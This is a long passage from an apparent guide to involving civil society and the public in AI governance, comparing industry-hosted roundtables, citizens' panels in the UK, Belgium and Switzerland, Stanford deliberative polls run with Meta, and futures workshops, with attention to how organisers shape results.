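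Having many partners made the events harder to compare. Google DeepMind let each partner structure its own discussion and report, and thinks a single organisation might have made common themes easier to see. Google DeepMind's *Genesis of the Project* lists some questions the events shared, but "How should AI be built?" is so broad that food specialists and security researchers could give answers that can't be compared. It would probably have helped to ask every group one narrow question, such as who should pay when an AI system causes harm, and to record the answers in the same form.

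### Inviting people

Georgetown University's CSET held its roundtable online in July 2023. *Skating to Where the Puck is Going* (Toner, Ji et al., 2023) lists all ten participants as its authors. Six of them worked for the hosts, three at CSET and three at Google DeepMind. The group could discuss technical risks without a primer, but it was poorly placed to speak for unions or community groups.

The RSA invited policymakers, teachers and other practitioners, and learners to its meeting in May 2023. The RSA's *AI and the Future of Learning* thanks, among others, four winners of the organisation's student design awards. Some students therefore attended, although prize-winning designers have probably had a better experience of education than most.

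Each extra guest also reduces everyone's speaking time. If a two-hour meeting is shared equally, ten people get 12 minutes each. Twenty people get six, or five if somebody opens with a 20-minute presentation. A company that wants to learn what ten charities think should send one or two staff and ask those staff to mostly listen.

### Pre-reading and the opening presentation

Google DeepMind found that the pre-reading strongly influenced how participants framed the conversation. It worked on the texts with its partners, hoping to give everyone a common starting point without steering them too much. Letting a critical organisation choose one of the texts can limit the steering. The organiser should also keep the reading short, because a charity with two policy staff can't spend a day preparing for a two-hour meeting.

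An opening presentation can frame a discussion just as strongly. At the CSET roundtable, Matthew Botvinick of Google DeepMind presented five ways in which developers were extending AI systems: handling images and sound as well as text, using tools, reasoning and planning more deeply, remembering more, and interacting with other systems. CSET's executive summary lists the same five without giving their source, which appears in a footnote in Google DeepMind's *Opportunities & Risks*. The list has aged well, but opening with it meant that the company chose which technical developments the group would start from.

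### Writing the agenda

The RSA's *The shifting landscape of learning and AI* (2023) sets out its roundtable agenda in unusual detail, with nine questions under three headings: viability (whether AI would work for personalised lifelong learning), desirability (whether people should want it) and feasibility (whether it could be done). Topics include inclusion, trust, ethics, regulation and finance. Three hours of discussion would allow 20 minutes for each question.

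All nine questions refer to AI-enabled personalised learning as "this ambition", and most ask what would help or hinder it, though one asks where people should avoid using AI. Participants still questioned whether "personalisation" was the right word and whether it worked. The RSA's final article recommends starting with why people learn and calls "what AI could we or should we use?" too narrow, which is a fair criticism of the RSA's own agenda.

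Generative AI, such as chatbots that produce text or images, dominated many of Google DeepMind's conversations. The company attributes this to "recency bias" and wants AI developers to teach civil society more about other kinds of AI. But some participants may have been talking about the systems their members were asking about. If the organiser needs to hear about another kind of AI, such as software that predicts which pupils will miss school, it can give that topic a separate slot with a worked example.

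Participants also agreed more easily on present problems than on how to handle possible future ones. Some groups discussed future governance without explaining how to get there from current arrangements. The company found that the Three Horizons model, which separates short-, medium- and long-term change, helped in some meetings. An organiser could also ask who would have to act first on each proposal and what they could do within a year.

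### Rules on attribution

Many policy roundtables use the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it, whom the speaker works for or who else was there. The ODI, a British non-profit that works on data, used the rule at a roundtable with civil society organisations, regulators and academics in October 2023, so its summary attributes nothing to individuals. The rule helps a regulator speak frankly, but it is less useful to a union that wants to show its members that it objected.

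Removing a speaker's name may not hide their identity. The RSA attributes one comment to somebody from a non-profit working on AI in tertiary education. Few such organisations exist, and an insider with the guest list could probably guess which one it was. Before the meeting, the organiser should say whether it will publish a list of participants and how it will describe them. It can also let anyone put a particular statement on the record, which suits a group with a public position.

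### Facilitating the discussion

Google DeepMind says it designed its agendas so that no single perspective would dominate. An agenda isn't enough if the most senior person in the room keeps talking, so a facilitator has to interrupt them. The facilitator should preferably come from neither the company nor an organisation it funds.

It also helps to have everyone write down their main concern before the first speaker starts. This gives quieter participants something to read out and records what they thought before hearing the company. When somebody proposes a conclusion, the facilitator can ask who disagrees and have the note-taker record the reasons, so that whoever drafts the report doesn't mistake silence for agreement.

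### Drafting the report and approving it

The participants in the CSET roundtable became the report's authors, though CSET says the report's themes don't necessarily reflect the views of either host organisation. The RSA wrote its own articles. At the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the government discussed the key points with the chair of each roundtable (UK Government, *AI Safety Summit 2023*, 2023). It published them on the day of the discussions, as host of the summit and not as government policy. A charity whose board must approve public statements couldn't have checked a text that quickly.

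The organiser should send the draft report to every participant and allow at least two weeks for corrections. Participants should be able to add a short dissent or remove their names. The organiser also needs to say who decides on the final text, because a co-convenor and a company may want different versions.

### Comparing two partners' reports with the company's summary

Google DeepMind also summarised the whole series for policymakers in *Pathways & Ideas*. CSET's participants had discussed whether governments should make companies test their systems and report dangerous capabilities, and CSET wrote that governments should encourage, "or perhaps require", companies to do so. *Pathways & Ideas* says that AI labs "can be incentivised" to do these things, and that passage does not mention requiring them to.

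The company kept many points that were awkward for it. It quoted CSET's warning that waiting for proof of dangerous capabilities would be irresponsible, and reported that too much AI expertise is in the private sector. It also told policymakers not to rely too heavily on tests of AI models, which companies often cite as evidence of safety.

The RSA's participants were more critical of the industry. They objected to the control that "tech giants" have, described regulation as a buffer against their dominance, and wanted more public money for AI in education. They also said that debates about regulation had left out children, parents and civil society. In its own summary, Google DeepMind recommended that developers consult students, parents and teachers while building a classroom tool. Such consultation is worthwhile, but it doesn't meet the participants' request for a say in regulation.

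Google DeepMind's *AI Policy Discovery*, the opening page of the series, also mistakenly credits the report on disability with a sentence about skills that complement AI. The sentence is the RSA's, and the company credits it correctly on another page. A partner who checked the text would probably have noticed the mistake.

These comparisons cover only two partners, and any summary of nine events has to leave things out. The comparisons still suggest that a co-convenor should publish its own report, as CSET and the RSA did, and ask to see the company's summary first. Google DeepMind lists the Chatham House report as "coming soon", so readers of that list had only the company's version of the discussion on data.

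### The working group at the Institute for Advanced Study

The June 2023 meeting at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, New Jersey, led to the most traceable output of the series. It formed the AI Policy and Governance Working Group. In April, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, had asked the public 34 questions about how to hold AI developers accountable. The group responded on 12 June, at most eleven days after it met.

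In its *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce on Policy for AI Accountability* (2023), the AI Policy and Governance Working Group asked for AI systems to be tested before and after release, with the relevant results made public. It wanted the government to require access to the technical workings of high-stakes systems and to scrutinise contract terms that forbid outside audits. It also proposed legal protection for researchers who audit systems in good faith. The 21 signatories, including Botvinick and his colleague Dorothy Chou, all signed in a personal capacity. Company staff could therefore support demands that their employer hadn't endorsed, but their signatures didn't commit the employer to meeting them.

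According to NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024), the agency received over 1,440 comments and an employee read every one. About 175 came from organisations or people writing on their behalf. Industry accounted for 48% of these and non-profit advocacy groups for 37%. *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024) set out the agency's eight recommendations, including independent evaluation of high-risk systems, better access for researchers and standard disclosures.

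NTIA's recommendations overlap a lot with what the working group wanted. But Goodman lists independent evaluation, access and standard information among the points many commenters agreed on, so NTIA could easily have reached the same recommendations without the group's letter. The record does establish that a roundtable produced a specific text, on time, for an official who had asked for one.

In September 2023 the AI Policy and Governance Working Group wrote to the UN Secretary-General's envoy on technology, who had called for papers on global AI governance. Its *Recommendations to the United Nations on Global AI Governance* (2023) argued that the UN should review what existing bodies could do before creating new ones. The paper also suggested that countries keep different rules but recognise one another's, with common minimum standards like those in civil aviation. Eleven of the seventeen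 signatories had also signed the June letter.

This advice is hard to reconcile with the Brookings paper, which described functions that international institutions for AI could perform. Google DeepMind drew on both in its summary but left out the group's caution about new bodies, so a policymaker who read only the summary would miss this disagreement within the series.

The group's influence on the UN is even harder to judge, because the UN's advisory body on AI involved more than 2,000 people in its work, according to its co-chairs in *Unlocking AI's potential for all through global collaboration* (The Strategist). The group continued its work, and in March 2024 it sent the AI Policy and Governance Working Group's *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce on Open Foundation AI Models* (2024) to the NTIA.

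### Larger and longer alternatives in Edinburgh and Montréal

In spring 2026 the University of Edinburgh ran a much larger event, the Edinburgh Data and AI Exchange. It brought together 99 people from government, the health service, finance, universities, civil society and the wider public for one day. The organisers called it a stakeholder assembly. Unlike in a citizens' assembly, many participants came from organisations with an interest in the outcome.

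The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* lists separate recommendations for the Scottish and UK governments, so officials can tell which government each one is meant for. That is harder to tell from much of Google DeepMind's summary. Participants wanted a law that would let private companies access Scottish health service data only if the public benefited. The report also proposed that new commercial data centres in Scotland set up trusts to share the gains with nearby communities.

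The main proposal was a permanent citizens' assembly on AI. Oliver Escobar, who designed the event, is a professor of public policy and democratic innovation, so it would be useful to know whether participants raised the idea themselves. The number of participants is another difficulty. In six hours of discussion in one room, 99 people would have less than four minutes each. At eleven tables of nine they would have 40 minutes each, but would hear only a small part of the discussion, and whoever wrote the report would have to merge eleven sets of notes.

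Researchers held four workshops with 20 participants in Montréal in 2024. *The urban right to AI* used these workshops and a review of earlier research to develop a model for involving the public at five stages of an AI system's life, from defining the problem to maintaining the system. Shared authority and a lack of resources were among the main themes. Holding a series of meetings allows organisers to bring a draft back for correction, which is difficult in a single day. The model is still a proposal about how cities ought to work, and because it combines the workshops with earlier research, it is hard to tell which parts came from the participants.

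The same dissertation describes a two-year project in which 30 community organisations helped set criteria for judging images of public spaces. Researchers then used people's preferences between pairs of images to adjust an image generator. In comparisons between the two versions, residents preferred the adjusted model's images 700 times and the original's 300 times, and were neutral 1,100 times. The improvement was modest, but the organisations had influenced a working system, which a roundtable report rarely does.

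### What civil society organisations gain

The most certain benefit for civil society organisations is access to AI companies. A small charity may wait months for a meeting with a leading company, but at a roundtable it meets the company's staff and sometimes government officials. Google DeepMind says that officials from several countries used the roundtables to ask for ideas on governing AI.

Participants also make contacts. Google DeepMind expected some of the most important results of its series to come from these contacts, and reported that several participants were exploring joint projects. It didn't name the projects, so this is weaker evidence than the working group's three published letters.

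A published report also gives an organisation something to cite. A parents' group that wants to join talks on school AI rules can point to the RSA's report, which was produced in partnership with an AI company and still says parents should be included. This is more persuasive than the group's own leaflet, at least to somebody who suspects the group of opposing technology.

Participants don't get a vote on what the company builds or releases, and nobody has to answer their recommendations. After its series, Google DeepMind promised more conversations, working groups on definitions and standards, and support for new initiatives, but it set no dates and didn't commit to responding to each proposal. NTIA didn't have to reply to the letter either, because US agencies must address significant comments when they make binding rules, but not when they just ask for views.

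Before accepting an invitation, an organisation can reasonably ask the company to respond in writing to each recommendation within three months and give reasons for any it rejects. If the company refuses, the organisation may still decide that the contacts it would make are worth a day of its staff's time.

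## Running a citizens' panel or deliberative poll on AI

Most members of a citizens' panel have never needed a position on AI, unlike roundtable guests, who usually arrive with their organisation's. The organiser therefore has to teach panel members about the subject before asking for their advice, and the teaching can shape the advice. A deliberative poll has the same problem, although it ends with a questionnaire instead of a set of recommendations.

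### The steps and where bias enters

Organisers first choose participants by lottery. For their 2025 assembly in French-speaking Switzerland, the University of Geneva and the AI centre at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, sent a survey to 7,000 random addresses, and 734 people answered. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) compares these respondents with the 177 among them who were willing and able to attend for four days. Graduates made up 44% of respondents and 49% of volunteers, while the share of people on the political right fell from 11% to 7%. A weighted lottery for the 40 places brought graduates down to 37.5% and the right up to 8%. The lottery couldn't correct for the nine in ten people who never replied, and the organisers suspect that some of them felt too unfamiliar with AI to answer.

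The next step is to brief the members. In the Belgian government's 2024 panel, members first watched and tried 15 AI applications and talked about what they thought and felt. Invited speakers then responded to their points. The government chose not to open with a lecture on AI because it would have set the framework for everything that followed (Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union, *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU*, 2024). The choice of applications could also have shaped the discussion, however. The organisers left out how AI works, on the grounds that citizens' expertise is social and not technological. This was probably a mistake, since the panel itself concluded that people need to understand where AI systems get their data and how developers train them.

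When members question experts, the choice of experts matters most. Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center, one of the organisers of the Swiss assembly, introduced AI on the first day and spoke again on the second. The assembly later recommended lasting public funding for AI research, with EPFL and Apertus, an open language model EPFL helped build, among its examples. Members may well have reached this view on their own, because 57% of survey respondents already trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, against 10% for technology companies. Members also gave EPFL 9.8 out of 11 for neutrality, but people can judge a speaker's tone more easily than notice a missing argument. An outside speaker on research funding would have made the recommendation more convincing.

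To stop confident people from dominating the small groups, the Swiss organisers used facilitators and an exercise that made members aware of unequal speaking time. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab uses software that queues speakers, prompts quiet ones and intervenes when people are rude. In a 2025 forum on AI glasses and other wearables, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) found that over 90% of American participants thought the software gave everyone a chance to take part, but 20% agreed that it sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions.

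Whoever drafts the text can leave out a disagreement or make a vague point sound firm. The Swiss organisers edited the text on a large screen in front of the members and printed the approved French wording unchanged. The Belgian members commented on their introduction on the final day, and the organisers either worked the comments in or added them at the end.

The result of a vote depends on which issues remain by then, even though voting may look like the fairest step. The Swiss groups reduced eight clusters of issues to five before they drafted any proposals, so an issue that was no longer listed separately had little chance of returning. Organisers can reduce this risk by publishing the discarded issues. Secret ballots and published vote counts also help, and the counts let readers tell a near-unanimous proposal from one that barely passed.

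Members should present the results themselves, because an organiser will be tempted to select the points that suit the audience. Panel members in Belgium did so on 25 May 2024 and, according to FPS Foreign Affairs' *Citizen's panel on AI issues*, also debated the follow-up with Belgian and European representatives.

### The People's Panel on AI

The UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 was mainly for governments, companies and specialists. A programme of public events called the AI Fringe ran alongside it in London. Connected by Data, a campaign group, convened the People's Panel on AI so that members of the public could watch these discussions and give a verdict. It took the idea partly from Oregon, where a small panel of voters studies a ballot measure and reports to other voters.

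The organisers had about six weeks to design and run the panel. They recruited 12 people from across England; one fell ill and the other 11 took part to the end. Hopkins Van Mil, a firm specialising in public dialogue, ran the discussions. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI* lists the supporters as the Mozilla Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Accelerate Programme for Scientific Discovery and the Kavli Centre for Ethics, Science, and the Public.

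Members first met on Zoom for two hours, the week before the summit. They then spent four days in London:

- On Tuesday afternoon they raised early questions about trust, privacy and the data that developers use to train AI.
- On Wednesday they went to Fringe sessions, tried generative AI tools and talked one to one with scientists.
- On Thursday they moved on to what government, industry, universities and civil society could do.
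- On Friday they agreed their recommendations and presented them at half past one.

Davies (2023), in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*, gives the seven recommendations, shortened here:

1. A global governing body for AI that includes citizens, impartial experts and governments, with the global south taking part.
2. A UK system of governance with citizens at its heart, in which roundtables of specialists supply evidence.
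3. Efforts to raise awareness of AI at school, at work and in the community, covering risks as well as opportunities.
4. Training to help people work alongside AI, perhaps with a tax fund that employers pay into.
5. A continuing national conversation that keeps the panel going.
6. Inclusive collaboration on a vision of life in which AI enhances and balances human needs.
7. Transparency at all times, for example through a "black box flight recorder" for AI models.

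The flight recorder is the most useful idea on the list. It would protect a company's intellectual property in normal times, but others could open it when something went wrong. A regulator could start working on it right away, whereas supporters of almost any policy could claim that it satisfies the sixth recommendation.

The panel also reviewed the summit and the Fringe. Members were glad to hear about jobs, elections and the comparisons with nuclear and airline safety. They wanted to hear more about the climate, the power of technologists and the harm AI already does through social media. They were also concerned about future harms, and asked for practical safety systems in case somebody used AI as a weapon of mass destruction.

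This review may be a better use of a short panel than the recommendations. Eleven people with four days can notice what a conference left out because they have just attended it, but designing a global institution takes longer. A weakness of the method is that the Fringe programme also served as briefing material, and its organisers hadn't balanced it for a citizens' panel.

Connected by Data says the exercise demonstrated the "feasibility, utility and value" of such reviews. It did show that they are feasible, but their utility and value depend on what other people did with the results. Connected by Data also published an independent evaluation.

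### Panels in Belgium, Switzerland and Ireland

The Belgian panel had much more time and money. Its organisers sent 16,200 letters and received 1,170 acceptances (7.2%). They addressed half the letters to less well-off people, who accept less often, and reserved about a third of the places for people under 26. Each member received €320, or about €53 for each of the six days, along with childcare if they had young children. Members could speak their own language throughout. Only three of the 60 dropped out. Even so, only ten members had left education before finishing upper secondary school, fewer than the 13 or so that the organisers' targets implied.

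The nine key messages cover work, education, the economy, research, the environment, false information, Europe's place in the world, global agreements and human control of AI. Most contain a general principle followed by more concrete "avenues to explore". For instance, the panel wanted the European Union to be able to inspect the datasets behind AI models and remove misused systems from the market. It proposed global agreements that willing countries would sign first and others could join later, as happened with landmines. It said AI must not prescribe drugs on its own, but recorded some members' view that AI could make diagnoses more objective.

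Parts of the text reflect the briefing. The section on work repeats a forecast that 7% of jobs will disappear, which members credited to the International Monetary Fund, then adds that specialists have no accurate forecast.

The organisers also surveyed members' attitudes to AI and democracy before and after the panel. In a group of 60, each person accounts for 1.7 percentage points, so three people changing their minds would shift a result by five points. Such a survey can show how the members' views changed, but it is a poor guide to how the Belgian public's views would have changed.

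The Swiss assembly met over two weekends. Members chose five issues, then wrote 20 proposals, some for society and others for politicians. They asked for a federal office for AI, an independent body to audit ethical compliance, a task force against cybercrime, and a label for work made by humans. One proposal would give more money to sports clubs, scouts and theatres, so that people keep meeting in person. Officials don't normally see this as part of AI policy, and a ministry would probably never have included it in a questionnaire.

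In the earlier survey, cyberattacks and other malicious uses were the most common concern, at 81%, and the assembly addressed them. The survey also found that 63% of respondents were very or extremely worried that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable. No proposal deals with this directly, although the preamble calls for limits on AI systems' autonomous decisions. The survey took place before the assembly, so it cannot show whether the public would have agreed with the proposals after four days of discussion.

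Ireland's jury on AI in health care had only 24 members. If its organisers had used a simple draw, a group that forms 5% of the population would have had a 29% chance of getting no seat. But the jury considered only one field, while the Belgians had to divide their time between hospitals, copyright and war. A health department can also act on advice about health care without persuading other ministries.

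The British, Belgian and Swiss panels agreed on several points. All three suggested that business should help pay for workers' adjustment to AI. The British proposed employer contributions, the Belgians a possible robot tax, and the Swiss a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. All three also asked for public education about AI and for citizens to stay involved. Davies, who attended the Belgian launch, noticed the overlap with the People's Panel too. The agreement is some evidence that the concerns are widely shared, but panels with similar formats and speakers might reach similar conclusions anyway. None of the panels set a tax rate or said how to prove that AI had caused a particular job loss, and people would probably disagree about both.

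### How a deliberative poll differs

Members of a citizens' panel write a text together. In a deliberative poll, participants each fill in a questionnaire alone before and after the discussions, and they don't have to agree. The organiser writes the proposals, so the results are percentages for and against each one.

*Beyond Polarization* (2026), which studies how opinions mix in deliberative polls, describes Stanford's usual procedure. A polling firm recruits a sample that resembles the population, and the organisers randomly assign people to take part or join a comparison group. Participants receive arguments for and against each proposal, then meet online in groups of about 5 to 12. The agenda typically has three to six items. At the end of a session, each group writes and ranks questions for a panel of experts.

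A poll can include hundreds of people and still give each of them more than a minute to speak, because the discussions take place online in many rooms at once. It also shows how large the minority is. However, participants can't add options. The People's Panel came up with its flight recorder during the week, but in a poll people could have voted for it only if the organiser had thought of it first.

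### What Stanford's polls on AI found

The 2023 forum on chatbots, run with Meta, had 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Its questions included whether chatbots should be human-like and whether people should be allowed to use them for romantic relationships. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) reports that people who used chatbots and people who didn't generally moved towards each other. A second forum followed in 2024 with about 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, and about 1,000 more in comparison groups, according to CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*. (CDDRL is the Stanford research centre that houses the lab.)

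In November 2025 the lab and Meta asked 319 Americans about AI glasses, which can record and interpret what the wearer sees. The table gives percentages before and after the discussions. The remaining participants placed themselves in the middle.

| Proposal | Support | Oppose | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses always process the surroundings and decide when to record | 18.2 → 16.0 | 54.7 → 72.7 | 13.3 → 3.9 |
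| Glasses choose what to record but ask first | 41.3 → 46.0 | 29.4 → 32.9 | 14.9 → 4.4 |
| The user controls all processing and recording | 72.5 → 85.5 | 8.5 → 3.4 | 10.0 → 1.9 |
| Governments decide how people use them in public | 31.6 → 38.9 | 48.8 → 46.4 | 10.6 → 3.2 |
| No rules on use in public | 35.8 → 24.3 | 47.9 → 64.5 | 8.3 → 0.4 |
| Workplaces and schools decide on use there | 62.7 → 80.4 | 20.6 → 8.5 | 6.7 → 1.7 |

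The last column explains much of the movement. Opposition to glasses that record without being prompted rose by 18 points while support fell by only about two, so most of the net change came from people who had been undecided or in the middle. Support for government rules in public rose by seven points, but the average rating rose only from 4.05 to 4.25. That change is small enough to be chance, so it may not reflect a shift towards regulation. Anyone quoting a deliberative poll should therefore give the figures for opposition and no opinion as well as support.

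The answers are also hard to turn into a law. After the discussions, 64.5% opposed having no rules for public places, but only 38.9% wanted governments to decide on them and 23.9% wanted companies to. 67.9% thought people should decide for themselves according to social norms, so many participants must have supported individual choice and also opposed having no rules. A legislator would need to ask them what sort of rule they had in mind, which is possible with a panel but not with a finished questionnaire.

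The lab asked participants about the same recording proposals again, this time set ten years ahead, when many people would be wearing the glasses. The answers hardly changed, with 82.6% still wanting user control. People's values on this point may be stable, but it is just as possible that a sentence about the future did little to change how they pictured the glasses. Some participants did expect the technology to handle autonomous recording better by then.

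Stanford's *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables* compares the American participants with about 250 in India. Both groups wanted control over recording. The Indian participants slightly preferred that governments set the rules for public places, so a company couldn't treat the American results as a global mandate.

Participants learned more about some topics than others. The share who could identify a description of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems, rose from 51% to 79%, and the share who knew what it means for a language model to hallucinate rose from 38% to 55%. The share who knew how AI models learn rose only from 40% to 47%, and the share who knew what data language models use rose from 12% to 13%. That last score is so low that the question may have been confusing. About half the participants still did not know how AI models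 learn when they gave their considered views on AI.

#### Why do people like AI more afterwards?

In all ten national samples that Stanford polled with Meta from 2023 to 2025, more people thought AI had a positive effect on their lives after deliberating than before. The figure rose from 77.2% to 88.7% in Nigeria, but only from 62.7% to 63.8% in South Africa. The Swiss assembly's members also reported a more favourable view at the end. CDDRL's *Science and Technology* summarises an experiment by Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues on using AI to place refugees, help welfare claimants into work and inform parole decisions. Participants in that poll also became more supportive, and it did have a comparison group.

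Participants may have felt better about AI because their fears were vague and eased as they learned more, because the briefing materials made AI look good, or both. It is reasonable to suspect the materials when an AI company is a partner. An organiser could test their effect by giving half the participants materials written by AI's critics, but the partners may not want to pay for it.

Among American participants, the positive share rose after deliberation from 49.8% to 54.4% in 2023 and from 38.2% to 47.2% in 2025. Even after deliberating, the 2025 participants were less positive than the 2023 participants had been beforehand. The lab puts the fall between the two final figures at 9.7 points, but its own numbers give 7.2. For 2025, its report compares participants with the comparison group only before the event, so readers can't subtract any change that would have happened without the discussions.

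#### AI agents and Colorado's law

Meta's partners in the November 2025 forum on AI agents included Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. The 503 American and Indian participants favoured agents for repetitive, low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical and financial ones. They became more open to the riskier tasks if the user had to approve the final action. Meta adds that participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent, and preferred to tell it about their culture rather than have it guess from their location or language.

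These findings, which Meta and the lab summarise without percentages, would be easy for the companies to accept. In the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, Joelle Pineau of Cohere says they underscore the importance of the company's existing priorities. A finding that the partners disliked would be a stricter test. According to the same announcement, another forum will take place in 2026 with more companies and a wider range of topics.

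In Stanford's October 2025 poll on Colorado's AI law, participants discussed AI in workplaces, health care and housing, as well as consumers' rights and the legal duties of companies that develop and use predictive systems. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab compared the 202 national participants with 273 people who didn't deliberate, and the 52 Colorado participants with 67 who didn't. Even a perfectly random sample of 52 people has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, so the Colorado results can reliably show only large majorities.

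Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Joins States Favoring AI Disclosure Over Audit Mandates* (2026) reports that the state narrowed the law in May 2026. Employers now have to tell workers about AI tools that guide hiring, promotion and firing. Seven months after the poll, some of its answers may concern duties that are no longer in the law. There is no sign that the poll caused the change.

### Objections and the organisers' replies

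Critics often object first to a panel's small size. A minister can fairly ask why 40 people should influence a policy for millions, and the EPFL AI Center itself warns that in a group this size a few refusals can noticeably change the balance between cantons. The best defence is that a panel is valuable for its reasons and ideas, which don't need a large sample. That defence fails if the recommendations are presented as what the public wants. Stanford addresses the objection by recruiting hundreds of people and a comparison group, which suits a question that already has a short list of answers.

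The objection about expert framing is harder to answer. The Belgian organisers relied on many speakers with different views and on an oversight committee that met four times. Stanford uses an advisory committee to check its briefing materials and invites experts who disagree. Both approaches are sensible, but the organiser still chooses the committee. Publishing the materials and the names of rejected speakers would let outsiders judge the selection, and would take almost no effort.

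Four days is also very little time to learn about AI. Henrietta Hopkins, who led the People's Panel discussions, described the seven recommendations as the tip of the iceberg and promised a fuller report. That helps readers understand how members reasoned, but it doesn't give members more time to learn. The Belgian timetable seems better. It left a month between weekends, so members could read, talk to their families and come back with doubts, and very few dropped out.

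The Belgian organisers deliberately kept the recommendations general. They asked how AI should develop instead of what particular bodies should do, because they expected technical details to go out of date quickly. They also meant the result as a message to society and not only to politicians. The worry about obsolescence is reasonable, as Colorado showed, but a government can endorse "help people without replacing them" and then do nothing. General messages are more useful for setting an agenda. For example, Press Club Brussels pointed out that EU policy didn't sufficiently cover the panel's concerns about deepfakes and the environment. An organiser who wants to do more than set an agenda could ask officials to join the drafting session for an hour and say which sentences they wouldn't know how to carry out.

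### What is left for civil society organisations

A panel chosen by lottery has no seats reserved for unions or charities. The Belgian government therefore collected contributions from civil society organisations, employers and unions separately, as part of the same public participation programme. Keeping them separate protects the panel from practised advocates, but it may annoy a union with 100,000 members, whose views could get less attention than those of 60 panel members.

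Organisations can still affect what members hear. For the forum on AI agents, groups including the Collective Intelligence Project and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights organisation, checked the briefing materials for balance and accuracy, and some reviewers answered participants' questions. In a deliberative poll, a reviewing organisation should also ask to see the questionnaire, since a balanced briefing can't make up for a question that leaves out the option its members want.

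The benefits to participants are modest but fairly well documented. In the wearables forum, 87% of American participants found the event valuable, and most thought they had learned a lot about people different from themselves. They didn't gain any say over what Meta builds. Organisations gain evidence about what people think after hearing both sides, though it may not support the organisation's own position. For example, the American results offered little support to a group campaigning for government control of AI glasses.

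Panel members also go home once the panel ends. The Belgian members called their work a first step and asked politicians to follow it up, but they had no office, budget or staff to check whether politicians had done so. An organisation that agrees with a recommendation can still be asking about it two years later.

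## Running a workshop in which participants construct futures

A futures workshop depends more on what participants imagine than on briefing materials, which are central to a panel or deliberative poll. This approach makes sense if the future is still open. *From Prediction to Foresight* argues that a prediction presents one fixed future and leaves little room for new initiatives, whereas foresight involves comparing several futures and judging which are desirable. Deciding how much structure to provide is hard, because people tend to retell films if they have none and have little left to invent if they are given a detailed scenario.

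### Critique, imagination and implementation

Jungk and Müllert's method keeps complaining, dreaming and planning apart, so that nobody kills an idea before the group has finished describing it.

In the critique phase, participants write on cards what is wrong with the present. The facilitator pins up the cards and groups similar ones, and participants choose the most important problems. Participedia's *Future Workshop*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of public participation, gives the usual limit as 20 people per discussion group, with at least one facilitator for each group.

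The imagination phase often opens with a warm-up such as a short meditation. Participants then turn their complaints into wishes, and nobody may object that a wish is illegal or too expensive. For example, teachers who complained that marking software can't explain its grades might imagine a school where every pupil can question the person or software that marked their work.

Participants take money, law and expertise into account again in the implementation phase. In Aalborg University's *Future workshop*, they criticise the selected ideas, choose one or more and work out practical steps. The organiser keeps a written record naming the people responsible for following up. ICJA's *Future workshop*, a guide from a German volunteer-exchange organisation, also calls for a deadline for each step and suggests bringing in outside experts at this stage.

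Guides disagree about how long a workshop takes. HIIG's *Criticise your utopia* (2022), a worksheet on digital futures from a Berlin research institute, allows between two hours and two days. In *Future workshop* (2022), von Meyer-Höfer and Elsasser say such workshops usually last a few months, and they count follow-up as a fourth phase. Participants can draw up a list of names in an afternoon, but only the longer version can show whether the people on it acted.

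The evidence that the method changes participants is thin. Bayer's *Transformative learning through Robert Jungk's "Future Workshop"* relies on facilitators who praise the method's value for learning. Facilitators are well placed to notice when a group becomes engaged, but they also have a stake in the method, and so may Bayer, who works at the Robert Jungk Library.

### Three Horizons

The Three Horizons model concentrates on the years between a group's immediate plans and its long-term vision, which the group may not have thought about. *Three horizons* (Sharpe, Hodgson and colleagues, 2016) presents the model as a practice for groups seeking far-reaching social change. The first horizon is the present system, which is gradually failing. The second is the untidy transition, when many innovations compete, and the third is the system people want.

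Participants usually draw the horizons as three overlapping curves and fill in the first and third before the second. They also look for existing signs of the third horizon and for parts of the first worth keeping.

Suppose a group is discussing welfare benefits. In the first horizon, claimants fill in long forms and wait for weeks. In the third, people receive what they are owed without having to ask. AI that reads applications belongs to the second horizon, and it could either sustain the first or lead to the third. An office could use it to process the same forms with fewer staff, or to find people who have never claimed. Zapnito's *Three Horizons Thinking* describes an innovation as "captured" when it serves the old system, as in the first case, and "harnessed" when it serves the new one, as in the second. It is more useful for the group to discuss which outcome is more likely, and who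 could change that, than whether AI is good for claimants.

The online guide *Three Horizons* makes a similar point when it compares the model with scenarios, which deal with uncertainty but place less emphasis on what people can do about it.

NPC's *The Three Horizons Framework*, written for charities, describes how health practitioners in Fife, Scotland, used the framework in 2001, when care for elderly people couldn't cope with winter demand. They looked for a working example of the future they wanted, found the Nuka health system in Alaska, and went to see it. A group discussing much more advanced AI can't visit a working example of that future, but it can visit institutions it might want to copy, such as a patient-run clinic or a public body that audits software.

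### Story completion and the workshops on AI agents

In story completion, the organiser writes the opening of a story and participants write the rest. The method suits people who dislike speaking in groups, and it lets the organiser collect everyone's version before the more confident participants start talking.

*Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design* (Schneiders, Kiden and colleagues, 2026) describes two workshops on AI agents, with eight and six members of the public, including students, priests, journalists and retirees. Participants continued a story that began "I woke up this morning" by explaining what extraordinary or awful thing an AI agent had done. They also made rough models of agents and told stories about how the agents would affect a community.

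A third workshop brought together 43 people from government, industry, research and non-profits. They worked in five groups to place the models on a timeline from 2025 to 2035, according to when somebody could build and deploy each one. They also judged whether the agents would work and what the agents would need from government and industry.

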